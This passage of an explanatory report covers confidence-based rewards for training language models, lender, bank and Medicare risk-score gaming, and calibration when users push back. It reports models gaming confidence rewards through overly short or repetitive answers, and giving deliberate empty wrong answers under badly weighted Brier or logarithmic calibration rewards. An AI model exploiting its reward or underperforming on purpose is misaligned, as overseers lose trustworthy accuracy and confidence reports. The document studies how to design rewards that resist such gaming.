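| AMC (school competition) | 42.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME (harder competition) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.1% | 34.2% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Average | 50.2% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 57.7% |

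About a third of the average gain also appeared with random rewards, so confidence can't explain that part, but it probably explains the rest. Across all six models, the entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. The largest gain, on AIME, was measured on only 30 problems.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence over the last stretch of a response correlated with accuracy much more closely than confidence over the beginning. Confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone was a poor guide. They warn that the method could "fail catastrophically" if the model is confidently wrong, and that using it in the real world without safeguards could be dangerous.

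### What happens in longer training

Intuitor's main experiment on the 3B model lasted only 58 updates. He et al. trained for longer, comparing five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They used about 17,000 mathematics problems for training and tested on two years of AIME problems and one year of AMC problems.

At first, the model trained with majority-vote rewards was at least as accurate on all three tests as the same model trained with an answer key. Later, its test accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so the reward curve alone would have suggested that training was going well. The reward also agreed less and less often with the grade an answer key would have given.

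Poor settings could have caused this, so the researchers varied four: the randomness of the samples, the number of answers per question, the penalty for moving away from the original model, and how much the model changed between rounds of sampling. Several of these affected when training collapsed. With 32 answers per question, it collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass through the data. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes.

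Sampling more answers per question made training fail sooner, even though it should make a majority vote more reliable. He et al. explain that a clearer majority pushes the model more strongly towards the most common answer. In an extreme experiment, they sampled answers once and then made 1,024 updates using the same votes. Agreement with the votes reached 100%, and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

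The five rewards failed in three different ways.

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Majority voting | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Few tokens, each with a high probability | Answers became too short |
| Entropy reward | Low average uncertainty per token | Answers filled up with repetition |
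| Average log-probability | High average probability per token | Answers filled up with repetition |

The slow decline is closest to pure sharpening. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so a model cannot raise the reward by changing the length or wording of its reasoning. Self-certainty was the least sensitive to the settings, but it improved accuracy less than some other rewards did.

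Answers became too short when the reward was the plain product of the token probabilities, because a model can raise that product by leaving out its reasoning. He et al. suggest that averaging over the tokens would probably reduce the problem.

But averaging creates the opposite incentive, to write longer answers. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.70 each, so its length-normalised sequence likelihood is 0.70. If the model adds 80 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.999, this score rises to 0.93. It would now pass the claims firm's threshold, even though the answer is no better. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the plain product made answers shrink rapidly, while the averaged version encouraged overlong ones and made training unstable. With an entropy reward, Qwen2.5 1.5B ended up repeating the same character, whatever the prompt.

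The second view explains these length effects well, since the models raised the score in ways that had nothing to do with solving problems. The slow decline fits the third view better. The model keeps strengthening the answers it already favours, without any apparent trick, until the harm from the wrong ones outweighs the benefit from the right ones. This is still gaming rather than drift, because training rewards a higher score, but it is harder to notice than a page of repeated text.

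### When these rewards still help

He et al. found that training on a small set of problems prevented collapse. They trained the same model for 600 updates on sets of different sizes. Accuracy held steady with 32 or 128 problems, but training collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. They argue that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. The measurements support this, as the model moved about twice as far from its original behaviour with 512 problems as with 32.

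This makes confidence rewards suitable for test-time training, in which a developer adapts a model to the questions it has to answer. Training with majority voting on 40 AMC problems improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME, and accuracy didn't later fall on either. Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly ran experiments of this kind, which may be why they saw gains and no collapse.

The researchers also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was wrong. After 100 updates, the majority vote was wrong on all 32, so the training had reinforced only wrong answers. The model's accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved. It cannot have learned the right answers from these votes, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps to commit to one line of reasoning, which helps on any problem where its most common answer is right. Early gains are therefore poor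 evidence that the reward identifies correct answers.

The starting model also matters. In a comparison of seven models, those that lasted longer before collapse also gained more from later training with an answer key. Larger models did not always last longer, as Qwen3 4B collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to choose which model to train, since measuring it took less than a fifth of the computation. This test requires an answer key, although they describe it as needing none, because they define collapse as the point where the reward agrees with the true grade less than 1% of the time.

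Rewarding confidence can also prepare a model for ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 3B for self-certainty during one pass through the data and for correct answers during a second. It reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with rewards for correct answers. An equal mix of the two rewards did slightly worse than rewarding correct answers alone. A model with too little knowledge gains nothing, and the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B stayed near zero.

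When an answer is much easier to check than to find, a model's reward can come from checking its own work instead of from its confidence. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression, then was prompted to check whether it used the right numbers and gave the right total. After about 200 updates, the model began to exploit weaknesses in its own checking, and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 1.7B, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. This reward also comes from the model, but it depends on whether the arithmetic is right. The claims firm could use a similar check for totals on an invoice, though not for a judgement about who caused an accident.

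### Deliberate errors for the sake of calibration

A developer with an answer key can reward calibration instead of high confidence. Damani and colleagues did this by adding a Brier term to the usual reward for correct answers. Tan and colleagues connected that reward to the abstention penalty. They also show that if the correctness and Brier terms are badly balanced, the model can get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating that it has no confidence in it.

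Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is the Brier term alone, an honest attempt with a stated confidence of 0.3 earns $-0.3 \times 0.7 = -0.21$ on average. Writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the confidence is therefore exactly right. The table compares this with two rewards that add 1 point for a right answer.

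| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance of being right | Deliberate error, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier term only | −0.21 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus the Brier term | 0.30 − 0.21 = +0.09 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus twice the Brier term | 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 | 0 |

Doubling the Brier term might seem a harmless way to put more weight on calibration, but it makes the deliberate error pay again. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right and the Brier term has weight $k$, an honest attempt earns

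$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,\bigl(1 - k(1-p)\bigr)$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $1 - 1/k$. With a weight of 2, the deliberate error scores higher on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly, while with a weight of 1 it never does. With the Brier term alone, it scores higher on every question, since even a model that is 95% sure loses 0.0475 points on average.

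Another common proper scoring rule is the logarithmic one, which gives $\ln c$ for a right answer with confidence $c$ and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a right answer also gets 1 point, a model can expect a higher reward from a deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

"Deliberate" describes only the effect, which can arise without any intent by the model as long as some of its attempts during training happen to be empty answers with low confidence.

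### Results with a small model

To test whether models exploit this, Tan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B on several sets of questions, using different rewards. For HotpotQA-Modified, they randomly removed two of the sources supplied with each question, which makes the question harder if a removed source was relevant. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are collections of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy after training.

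| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath: hard | DeepMath-103K: medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 39.4% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
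| Correctness plus logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

When the reward was only the Brier or logarithmic term, the model stopped attempting almost every question. It became the useless forecaster that Kalai and colleagues had imagined, which is always wrong but perfectly calibrated. Judged by ECE alone, the training would have looked successful.

The doubled Brier term had a subtler effect on HotpotQA-Modified. Compared with the reward for correctness alone, accuracy fell by a relative 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. This matches the calculation, since a deliberate error raises the expected reward only when the model is likely to be wrong. The logarithmic term, which has a higher threshold, did more damage.

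Such selective failure could go unnoticed, because overall accuracy might still rise if the model improved on easy questions while failing difficult ones it could previously answer. The claims firm would then have a model that handled routine claims well but failed on complicated ones. Low confidence scores would at least send the complicated claims to staff, but the firm would have paid for training that removed some of the model's ability.

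With the doubled Brier term, an empty answer earns more reward when the model's chance of being correct is below 50%, but this threshold does not fully predict whether training will lead the model to give empty answers. On BigMath, the doubled term did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. On DeepMath-103K, the same reward led to complete collapse, although the model could answer about 40% of the medium problems when trained for correctness. The outcome also depends on what the model tries during training, a question that Tan and colleagues leave to later research.

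### Conditions for a reward that resists this gaming

Tan and colleagues write a general reward as two functions: $f(c)$ for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

- Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one.
- For any true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward must be highest when the model states $c = p$.
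- If the model reports honestly, its expected reward must rise with its chance of being right.

The second condition is the definition of a proper scoring rule. The Brier term and its doubled version both meet this condition, but they can still reward deliberate errors if nothing offsets them. The third condition prevents this by ensuring that a better attempt always earns a higher reward.

Checking the third condition turns out to be simple. Under honest reporting, the expected reward is $c\,f(c) + (1-c)\,g(c)$. If the second condition holds, the slope of this expression is

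$$f(c) - g(c)$$

The expected reward therefore rises as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. The reward for a right answer, $f$, rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong one, $g$, falls, so the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence. A developer only has to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero.

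| Reward | Right answer, confidence near 0 | Wrong answer, confidence near 0 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term only | −1 | 0 | No |
| 1 for a right answer, plus the Brier term | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 for a right answer, plus twice the Brier term | −1 | 0 | No |
| 1 for a right answer, plus the logarithmic term | Falls without limit | 0 | No |

The reward that Damani and colleagues chose is right on the boundary, so any weight above 1 on the Brier term would have broken it. A lower weight and a floor on the confidence the model can state can also make the logarithmic term safe. With a weight of about 0.19, a floor of 0.5% is enough. In the experiments, this version kept accuracy close to that of the reward for correctness alone.

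Rewards that meet the conditions can still push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. With the Brier term, overstating or understating a true chance of 0.7 by 0.2 lowers the average reward by 0.04 points. Another safe reward gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. With this reward, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the average by 0.13 points, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. A firm that loses more from accepting a wrong answer than from an unnecessary review might prefer a model that errs towards underconfidence.

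Across the models and question sets, rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more overconfident models. Rewarding only correctness, regardless of confidence, produced the most overconfidence.

A reward that meets all three conditions can still give poor results. The cautious reward meets them, but the model trained with it scored only 22.6% on the medium DeepMath-103K problems, compared with 39.4% for the model trained on correctness alone. The conditions remove the incentive to answer wrongly, but a model may still learn less from one reward that meets them than from another.

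These findings partly support both the first and second views. A proper scoring rule by itself created an incentive to stop answering, and the model learned to do so in training, as critics of confidence scores would expect. But a small change to the reward removed that incentive, and accuracy recovered. Rewards based on confidence alone have no comparable fix, because without an answer key a developer cannot make a right answer earn more than an equally confident wrong one.

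The evidence comes from small models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters, and from questions with one answer that a program marks as right or wrong. Many claims don't have such an answer. An assessment of damage, for example, can be partly right, and the conditions don't cover partial credit. Errors in the answer key would also distort the confidence that the model learns to state. If a claim lacks an essential document, it isn't clear whether the reward should favour "not enough information" with 100% confidence or a best guess with confidence close to zero.

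## What risk scores in lending, insurance and medicine show

Institutions use risk scores to rank people or loans by expected cost or the chance of a bad outcome. Banks, insurers and hospitals have relied on these scores for decades in decisions that affect large sums of money and people's health. They usually learn later which borrowers defaulted and which patients fell ill, so their records show how gaming and drift work outside experiments with small language models.

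### Mortgage lenders that stopped asking questions

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. American lenders sold about 35% of them to investors in 1997–2000 and about 70% in the following years, a practice called securitisation. To value the loans, investors and rating agencies relied on statistical models that predicted defaults from recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

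Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that models for predicting loan defaults stopped working because securitisation changed what lenders did. A lender can learn things that no form records, such as that an applicant may soon lose their job. Finding this out takes time, and the lender can't prove it to an investor, so it doesn't affect the price of the loan. A lender that sells its loans therefore gains by approving anyone who looks good on the recorded facts.

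Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper and 20 of them would default. One lender keeps its loans, so it interviews every applicant, spots 10 of the future defaulters and turns them away. Of its 90 loans, 10 default, a rate of 11%. Another lender sells its loans, so it skips the interviews and lends to all 100, and 20% default. A model fitted to the first lender's records would still predict 11% for the second lender's loans.

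Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in the working-paper version of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime loans that lenders had sold. They fitted a default model to about 268,000 loans issued from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years.

| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
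| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

The loans appeared to get safer between 2001 and 2005. The predicted rate fell by almost half, partly because the average credit score rose from 611 to 639.

Interest rates suggest that lenders were using less unrecorded information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Borrowers with the same credit score also paid increasingly similar rates, especially those with low scores, for whom an interview matters most. If cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, rates at a given score should have become more varied.

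To isolate the effect, Rajan and colleagues compared loans with full documents on income and assets to loans with few or none. Interviews matter more when there are few documents, so the model should make larger errors on those loans. For loans from 2001 and 2002, its errors were about the same for both kinds. For loans from 2006, it underpredicted defaults by 20 percentage points when documents were scarce and by 10 points when they were complete. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same postal areas, so local job losses and house prices should have affected them similarly. The researchers also used the earliest loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. The average error was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

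Falling house prices explain much of the error on loans issued in 2005 and 2006, but a large error remains after accounting for them. For these loans, the researchers refitted the model each year and gave it the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. This reduced the error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. Falling prices can't explain the errors on loans issued up to 2004, because national house prices were still higher two years after those loans began.

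*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) presents a more serious challenge. Kiefer and Mayock used millions of mortgages of all kinds issued from 2004 to 2016, trained a model on each year's loans and tested it on the loans from every year. Private securitisation of the kind that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared by 2008, but models kept failing. A model trained on home-purchase loans from 2007, about 12% of which defaulted, overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 363%. One trained on 2015 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 84%. Even with perfect knowledge of later house prices, interest rates and unemployment, a model trained on 2009 loans overpredicted defaults in 2015 by 42%. A random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method, usually did worse than the standard statistical model.

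Kiefer and Mayock attribute these errors to changes in the economy. A small down payment is much riskier when house prices are about to fall than when they are about to rise, so its link with default differs from year to year. This drift produces both underprediction and overprediction. Gaming by lenders who want to sell loans should make a model underpredict defaults, so it can't easily explain the overprediction after 2008. But drift doesn't readily explain why errors before the crisis grew so much faster for poorly documented loans. Both probably contributed to the errors in 2005 and 2006, but the data aren't sufficient to separate their effects precisely.

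### Two estimates of the same company's risk

The mortgage lenders gained from a score that someone else had built. Banks that calculate their own capital requirements have more control over the score. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses, and regulators require a minimum amount for each loan. Under international rules known as Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could base this minimum on its own estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year, so a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed.

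In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the change using loan records from the German central bank. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the new approach, mostly the largest. Supervisors had to approve the risk models for each group of loans separately, which took years. In the meantime, the same bank reported default estimates both for loans where the estimates determined how much capital it had to hold and for loans where they did not yet do so.

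| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1%, 3.0% | 1.9%, 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Because the two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, the researchers compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because under standard loan contracts a company that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them. The estimate that affected the capital requirement was 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the requirement for a typical company by 12.5% to 17.5%.

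The banks charged higher interest on the loans they rated as less risky. This suggests they knew these loans were riskier than the official estimates implied, although interest rate data covered only a small part of the sample. An unexpected recession is also a poor explanation, since it should have affected both groups, and the gap between them persisted through the downturn and the recovery. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by 34.7 billion euros, or 76%.

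The underestimates were also largest where banks had most to gain. Estimates were furthest below actual default rates for safe borrowers, where the formula is steepest and a small reduction in estimated risk saves a relatively large amount of capital. Banks short of capital also reported lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

When a group of loans moved to the new rules, the estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have simply entered lower numbers. The shortfall was larger among new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans issued in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans issued in the year before it. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing fraud. The banks' models allowed judgement about matters such as the quality of a company's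 management, and a bank that gains from a low estimate has little reason to look for signs of risk.

The models that determined capital were better than the others at separating companies that defaulted from companies that did not, but were poorly calibrated. A supervisor who checked only how the models ranked companies would have found nothing wrong.

### Diagnoses that raise an insurer's income

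Members of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities, can instead choose a private plan, known as a Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the insurer a basic amount for each member, multiplied by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded diagnoses. If the basic amount is $12,000 a year, a diagnosis that adds 0.2 to the score brings the insurer another $2,400, whether or not the member needs more care. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each service, so they gain little by recording every diagnosis.

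In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) found that people in private Medicare plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. Comparing the two groups' scores directly would be misleading, because healthier people may prefer private plans, so Geruso and Layton compared average scores across whole local markets as the share of people in private plans changed. If people switch plans and doctors record the same diagnoses as before, the market's average score stays the same. If private plans add 10% to their members' scores, the average rises by about 1% when another 10% of the market joins them.

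Many of the extra diagnoses may be genuine. An insurer that sends a nurse to a member's home can find illnesses that a doctor never wrote down. But the government sets the payment for each diagnosis using costs in traditional Medicare, where doctors tend to record an illness when they treat it. A diagnosis that someone went looking for probably predicts lower costs than one recorded during treatment. More thorough records can therefore make the score a less accurate measure of cost, even if every entry is true.

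MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will spend 76 billion dollars (14%) more on members of private plans in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for about 22 billion dollars of the extra spending, according to a MedPAC analyst quoted in Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026). That is about 4% of what traditional Medicare would have spent on these members.

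Most of the gap comes from who joins private plans. People who cost less than their risk score predicts tend to join them, which raises payments by roughly 11%, according to a MedPAC press release (2026). This can happen without anyone adding a diagnosis. Two people with the same recorded illnesses have the same score, but if the healthier one is more likely to choose a private plan, the government overpays for that plan's members on average.

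The size of the coding effect is in dispute. *MedPAC – with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by leaders of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. The analysis puts the effect at only 1.5% to 2%, which would be roughly 8 to 11 billion dollars in 2026. The Alliance has an interest in a low estimate, but the disagreement also reflects how hard the effect is to measure. MedPAC acknowledges that analysts often can't separate the causes of the overpayment with the available data. Unlike a mortgage default, the diagnoses the same person would have had under the other system can't be observed.

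### Hospital scores that age or travel badly

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients need closer attention. Nobody gains much by inflating these scores, so most of their failures come from drift or from using a score in a new place where it never worked well.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict kidney injury among patients in American veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. All seven still ranked patients by risk as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. Kidney injury had become less common, but the models still reflected the old rate. The predictions of random forests and neural networks stayed closer to the observed rates than those of standard statistical models, the opposite of what Kiefer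 and Mayock found for mortgages.

A sepsis score from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, performed worse in an outside test than Epic had reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The score's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

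The Michigan test covered less than a year at one hospital, so it shows only that the score did not perform there as Epic had reported, not that it had become worse over time. Wong and colleagues found evidence of change over time in a separate study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). The share of patients who triggered an alert more than doubled as the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Some of those alerts may have been useful, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but a threshold that gave staff a manageable workload in January 2020 produced a very different one in April.

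A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found an AUROC of 0.62 when it included only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When it also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell to about the level of guessing. The score seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, so its apparent accuracy overstated its usefulness.

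### Predictions that change the outcome

An accurate risk score can also look wrong because people used it to reduce the risk. Suppose a hospital accurately gives 100 patients a sepsis score of 0.40, meaning that 40 of them would develop sepsis without extra care. The hospital gives extra care to everyone who scores above 0.30, which halves their risk, so only 20 of the 100 develop sepsis. In a calibration test, the score then appears to be 20 percentage points too high.

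If the hospital recalibrates, similar patients get a score of 0.20 next year. This is below the treatment threshold, so nobody treats them, and 40 out of 100 develop sepsis. The score now looks far too low. The next recalibration moves it back to 0.40, and the cycle starts again. No score would pass the test, because any score above 0.30 leads to a sepsis rate of 20%, and any lower score leads to 40%.

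Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study such cases in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data produced by its own use, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

A stable score can exist if the hospital responds more gradually. Suppose that patients with higher scores receive more care, so that the share who develop sepsis depends on the score $s$ as follows:

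$$r(s) = 0.40 - 0.5s$$

A score of 0.40 leads to a rate of 0.20. Recalibrating to 0.20 leads to a rate of 0.30, and further rounds give 0.25, 0.275 and 0.2625. The scores settle at about 0.267, where $r(s) = s$. They converge because changing the score changes the outcome by only half as much. If outcomes moved by more than the score did, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, for suitable loss functions, repeated retraining approaches a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to its predictions.

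Even a stable score may not be the one a doctor needs. The score of 0.267 correctly predicts the share of patients who will develop sepsis under current care. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs the risk without treatment, which is 0.40. To estimate that, the hospital has to record who received extra care and adjust for its effect, and ordinary recalibration does neither.

The effect can also run the other way. If a lender charges more interest to borrowers with poor scores, the higher payments may cause some of them to default, and the score then looks more accurate than it would have if all borrowers paid the same rate.

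### Remedies and how well they worked

Regular recalibration, the usual answer to drift, reduced the error in the mortgage data but did not remove it. When Rajan and colleagues refitted their model each year on all earlier loans, its error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 percentage points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. These figures overstate what was possible at the time, because whether a 2005 loan defaults within two years is not known until 2007, too late to help assess loans in 2006. Standard & Poor's, a major rating agency, raised its predicted defaults for loans without documents by about 60% in November 2007, after the crisis had begun.

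Recalibration works better when conditions are stable. In Kiefer and Mayock's study, a model trained on purchase loans from 2012 had errors between −20% and +5% over the next four years. Training on loans from both good and bad years made the standard model more reliable but helped the random forest only a little.

The German evidence gives less reason to expect recalibration to cure gaming. The rules already required banks to check their models every year and adjust them if the estimates did not match actual defaults. Yet the estimates that determined capital were below actual default rates in all five years that Behn and colleagues studied. The banks were responsible for correcting the estimates but benefited from leaving them too low.

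Medicare instead reduces the payment. By law, CMS must cut private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset their more intensive coding. The cut lowers the government's bill, but it applies equally to every insurer. Suppose one insurer records diagnoses just as traditional Medicare would, and another raises its scores by 10%. After the cut, an average member's score is 0.94 with the first insurer and about 1.04 with the second. The first insurer loses 6% of its income for that member, while the second is still almost 4% ahead. The second also keeps nearly all the extra payment for each further diagnosis.

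Between 2024 and 2026, CMS also phased in a new version of the score itself, which dropped more than 2,000 diagnosis codes that had counted toward payment, including some that private plans recorded unusually often. According to MedPAC figures reported by Word & Brown, payments to private plans exceeded the cost of traditional Medicare by 21% in 2023, 18% in 2024, 17% in 2025 and a projected 14% in 2026. The decline coincides with the new version, although other changes over those years may have contributed. Removing a code takes away the reward for recording it, which a uniform cut does not. Insurers can respond by looking for diagnoses that still count, so CMS will probably have to revise the list again.

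Bank regulators have set a floor on how far a bank's own risk estimates can reduce its required capital. Under the final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine that capital, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030, so its effect is still unclear. The German figures suggest that it would affect only large distortions. The average risk weight was 49.0% for loans under the banks' own models and 61.6% for loans under the standard approach. The first is about 80% of the second, which is above the floor, even though the estimates behind it were much too low. This is a rough comparison, since the loans differed and the floor applies to a bank's whole balance sheet. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, but it doesn't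 change the incentive to lower them until the bank reaches it.

Audits can compare scores with evidence that the scorer doesn't control. In 2013, the European Central Bank reviewed the loans of 25 German banks, which then had to set aside about 3 billion euros more for losses on company loans. The increases tended to be larger at banks that used their own models more, although the correlation was only 0.33. Behn and colleagues also found that banks underestimated risk less for companies with a public credit rating. They suggest that banks were more careful when a supervisor could easily compare their estimate with an outside one. Only about 0.1% of the companies in the data had such a rating, but the finding fits the general pattern.

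CMS audits samples of diagnoses by checking them against patients' medical records. These audits can find illnesses that a patient never had, but they can't identify true diagnoses that raise payments and that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have bothered to record.

### How far the comparison with language models holds

Language models' confidence scores can fail in many of the same ways. The German banks' models ranked companies well but their estimates were too low, and a vendor could similarly inflate a language model's confidence scores without changing their order. The claims firm could also undermine a score, as the mortgage lenders did, if its staff stopped checking what the score leaves out. Hospital scores went out of date as patients and treatment changed, and a firm that replaces its language model every few months should expect its old calibration to go out of date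 faster.

Performative effects, where a score changes the outcome it predicts, apply only partly to confidence scores. A sepsis score can change whether a patient becomes ill. A confidence score can't change whether the model's answer was right, but it can change what the firm records. If staff correct every low-scoring answer and the database keeps only the corrected version, low-scoring answers will appear to be nearly always right. The firm can avoid this by storing the model's original answer next to the correction.

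The largest difference is that lenders and hospitals eventually learn the outcome. A bank finds out within months that a borrower has stopped paying, whatever score it assigned. Without those defaults, nobody could have shown that the German estimates were too low. Many answers from a language model are never checked against an outcome. A customer the claims firm underpays may complain, but one it overpays probably won't, so the errors the firm learns about are a biased sample. In this respect the firm is closer to Medicare than to a bank, since the long dispute over whether coding adds 4% or less than 2% also has no outcome to settle it.

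Lenders also produced a second signal that the firm lacks, the interest rate, which reflected a bank's judgment of a loan when its own profit depended on being right. The nearest equivalent would be the fee a vendor would charge to cover its model's errors. If a vendor states 98% confidence but wants 10 dollars to insure each answer against a 125-dollar loss, its fee allows for an error rate of up to 8%.

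Behn and colleagues had to rely on a reform that happened to make some estimates count and others not, but the firm can set up that comparison itself. It could randomly split its claims in half and tell the vendor that the fee depends only on the scores in one half. Without gaming, the average score should be about the same in both halves, so a clear difference would reveal gaming even if the firm knew none of the correct answers. The test would miss a vendor that inflated scores equally in both halves. It would also miss drift, which affects both halves alike, so the firm would still need to check some answers to detect it.

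## Confidence when the user disagrees

So far, the claims firm's model has answered each question once. If the firm lets customers chat with the model, a customer who expected a larger payment can reply that the answer is wrong. The reply contains no new document or fact, but the model has to answer again, with a new confidence score. The firm chose its threshold of 0.92 using first answers, so that threshold may not work for second answers.

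Customers may cause drift by objecting out of honest doubt. They are gaming the system if they have learned that objections change the model's answer and keep objecting until it changes. In both cases the errors will tend to cost the firm money, because few customers object to an offer that is too high.

### Calibration at the second turn

Zhang, Li and colleagues, who compared confidence scores on models' first answers, also measured what happened when a user objected. They introduced ECE at turn $T$, which is the ordinary ECE computed only from the answers given at that turn. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. An ECE computed over whole conversations could hide miscalibration, because underconfidence at one turn can cancel overconfidence at another.

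The models had to answer in one to four words. The researchers then replied with one of eight messages, picked at random, whether or not the answer was right. Depending on the message, they asked if the model was certain, told it to reconsider, claimed that most people would disagree, complained of being misled or called the answer stupid. Seven of the messages gave no evidence, and the eighth suggested a different answer. The table shows the ECE on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, before and after this reply.

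| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4%, 26.4% | 24.1%, 33.4% | 10.2%, 15.5% |
| Self-consistency | 19.8%, 28.1% | 15.0%, 25.5% | 30.7%, 36.2% |
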